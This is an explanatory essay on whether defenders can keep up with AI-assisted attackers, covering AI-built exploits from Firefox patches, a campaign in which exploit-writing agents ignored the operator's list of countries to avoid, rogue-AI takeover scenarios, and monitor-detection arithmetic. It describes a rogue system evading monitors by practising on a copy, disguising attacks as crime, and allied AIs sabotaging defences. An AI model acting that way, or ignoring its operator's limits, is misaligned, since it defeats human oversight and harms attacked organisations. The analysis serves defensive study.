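Attackers used to need weeks to exploit a flaw after its fix was released. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and that 16 of 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis took attackers a month or more to exploit. By contrast, the AI model Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches.

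*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) shows that a cheap open-weight model can do this too. It reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

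In the earlier example, defenders with frontier models had three months to spare. But if they publish the fix at the start of a two-month rollout and attackers need two days to exploit it, users who update last are exposed for almost two months. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but a fix that becomes public just after a release could still leave users exposed for five or six days. The defenders' stronger model doesn't help during that time, because the fix hasn't reached users' machines.

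Several details make the study less alarming. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on them. The $1,000 figure excludes more than $100,000 spent on preparation and testing on Firefox. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

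Real attackers already use AI to exploit recently disclosed flaws. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe an operator who attacked a print-management program with a few hundred agents running on a cheap open-weight model. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The campaign compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents also ignored the operator's list of 28 countries to avoid. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google has found a tool designed to write exploits like these.

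Once a fix is public, the speed of deployment can matter more than the strength of anyone's model. Software makers can keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and shorten the time between test versions and releases, and users can install updates at once, all without a frontier model.

Faster deployment helps less against a rogue frontier system, which may find flaws that nobody has fixed. In the table, cutting deployment time from two months to a week reduces the exposure from seven months to a little over five. The remaining exposure comes from the lag, which a defender can remove only with better models or with systems that have fewer flaws.

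### Hardening systems in advance

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks defenders can remove most of the flaws that matter. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) addresses a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes control of the world and kills almost everyone in 2030. He objects that the leading AI in this scenario becomes enormously more capable while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

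Buterin accepts that an attacker with a bug finder that nobody else has would find many bugs in the short term. But if good tools are widely available, developers can find the bugs before they release a program, or prove mathematically that its critical parts behave as intended. He expects bugs to persist in software where security isn't critical or where people struggle to specify what they want, but not in systems that keep people alive.

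If he is right, the defender's model matters less than it seems. A program with no exploitable flaws is as safe against a frontier model as against a weak one. A simple program can also check a mathematical proof, so a defender doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. Some physical defences, such as air filters, also work equally well whichever model helped to design them. Buterin estimates that better air, rapid detection of infections and stronger immune responses could together cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20.

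He sets three conditions. The rogue AI must not control all of the local authorities responsible for physical security, and it must not be able to hack all of their defences at once. It must also not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare a defence. On the last point, he wants people to have their own AI, only slightly less capable than the one trying to persuade them. He concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead.

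In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, feared that aligned AI systems six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose. He would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. Tom Davidson, who also studies fast AI progress, thought a six-month gap seemed fine, because a takeover that depends on physical infrastructure would take years to prepare.

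By Kokotajlo's standard, open-weight models are too far behind in hacking ability once the internal lead is included, while a rival company's flagship is close to his three-month limit. But he was describing a period of extremely fast progress, when a six-month lag would mean a much larger gap in ability than it does now. Davidson's reply also applies better to factories and weapons than to a cyberattack, which can be over in a day.

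Another objection is that AI would develop the defences. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argued that if the best AI systems were all allied, they could fail to build any defence that would stop them, or build it badly. Having more AI companies might not help, since they would train their models with similar methods and data. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their best defensive ideas and checking whether the AI had left any out. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what an omission meant. A defender with several models could also ask each one for its best defensive ideas, and a weaker model would be useful if it named an important defence that the strongest one had omitted.

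Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, objected on more practical grounds that people rarely build defences before a disaster, and often not after one. He asked where the AI was that could talk someone out of a psychosis induced by another AI. The record since then is mixed. Firefox fixed many of its flaws before criminals had a comparable model, but many other projects did not. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* gives one reason to build such defences anyway. Defences strong enough to stop a rogue superintelligence would also work against a person or state that controlled an obedient one.

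### An attacker needs only one opening

Attackers can use any flaw that the defender has missed, whereas the defender has to find them all, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out. If a system has N flaws that the attacker can exploit, and the defender independently closes each with probability c, the chance that none remains is

cᴺ

If a defender has an independent 99% chance of closing each of 50 such flaws, it has a 61% chance of closing them all. At 95% per flaw, that chance falls to 8%. A model that is slightly worse at finding flaws can therefore leave a system much less secure.

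However, one open flaw is seldom enough for the whole attack. An intruder usually has to move through the network afterwards, and the defender may need to notice only one of those moves. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as on AISI's simulated company network. A monitor with a 5% chance of noticing each step has an 81% chance of noticing the attack before it ends, while a weaker monitor with a 2% chance per step has a 48% chance. The weaker monitor misses many more attacks, but it still catches far more than 2% of them.

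The monitor's chances of catching each step are unlikely to be independent in practice, because a rogue system that had practised on a copy of the monitor would choose steps that the monitor misses every time. Someone also has to respond to the alarm in time, which didn't happen at Hugging Face.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in live contests where they had to both attack and defend. When a defence counted only if it kept the services running, the rates of successful defence and initial access did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Attacks with several stages often failed to finish within the 15-minute limit, while defending agents often dealt with exploitable inputs more quickly. This is evidence against the idea that attackers always have an advantage. But both sides worked under the same constraints, so the result is only weak evidence about how a weaker defender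 would do. A rogue system could also take weeks instead of 15 minutes.

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that if defence were easier in one field, a hostile superintelligence would attack in another. Near-equal results in one kind of contest are therefore only mildly reassuring. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* discusses earlier work in which further investment by both sides can eventually favour the defender, but adds that this matters only if companies invest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats how to shift the balance towards defence as an open question.

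### Abilities that numbers can't replace

AI models gain some abilities suddenly, and a hundred models that lack such an ability may be no more useful than one. Kimi K3, for example, failed on all 41 of the hardest exploits. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described how such jumps could widen a leader's advantage. The ratios of power between AIs stay the same if they all improve exponentially at the same rate, but a small lead grows if improvement is faster than exponential. In the worst case, whoever makes a great leap first can use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

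However, other developers also make these leaps, usually within months. GLM-5.3 built some exploits only weeks after Kimi K3 had failed to build them. A missing ability is therefore dangerous mainly if the rogue system can do something irreversible before the defender's model gains that ability. Copying itself to computers that nobody can trace might be irreversible, but stealing a password usually isn't, because the defender can change the password.

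Defenders can also benefit from an ability they lack, as with the move to post-quantum cryptography, but only if someone who has it warns them in time and offers a remedy. If only the rogue system knows about a weakness, a weaker defender can at best limit the damage, for example by keeping critical machines off the network and storing backups offline.

### Measures that defenders may be unwilling to use

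A defender may have a measure that would work and still not use it. Vox explains that a rogue AI could copy itself across many servers, so stopping it might require shutting down large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, examined three extreme options: a worldwide internet shutdown; an electromagnetic pulse, which destroys electronics, from a nuclear explosion at high altitude; and specialised AI tools used against the rogue system.

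Hesitation can be reasonable. Suppose a shutdown costs C, the attack would do harm H if nobody stopped it, and the shutdown has a chance w of working. It is worth the cost only if the probability that the threat is real exceeds

C / (w × H)

If a rogue system's attack would do ten times as much harm as a shutdown, and the shutdown has an even chance of working, defenders should act when they are more than 20% sure they face a rogue system. If the attack would do a hundred times as much harm, the threshold falls to 2%. People under pressure may well demand much more certainty, and a rogue system could delay them by making its attack look like ordinary crime. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which participants found they needed to know who was attacking before they could shape an international response.

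A weaker monitor adds to the problem. If most of its alarms are false, one more alarm hardly raises the probability that the threat is real, and officials will wait for better evidence while the rogue system spreads. Confirmation from a second, independent model would then be especially valuable, even if that model were too weak to stop the attack.

*Pivotal act intentions* argues that an AI company planning to shut down all its rivals by force would be hard to manage and tempted to act rashly before others could stop it. Buterin prefers defences that make potential victims harder to hurt, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central system built to hunt down threats. Kokotajlo replied that this isn't always possible. For example, societies catch murderers because they can't give everyone body armour.

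Smaller measures are easier to justify. In the example, a step that costs a tenth as much and works equally well is worth taking at 2% certainty instead of 20%. Hugging Face ended the July intrusion by cutting network access to its own systems, which required no international agreement. A hospital or bank that has practised working offline for a day could do the same in response to a single credible alarm.
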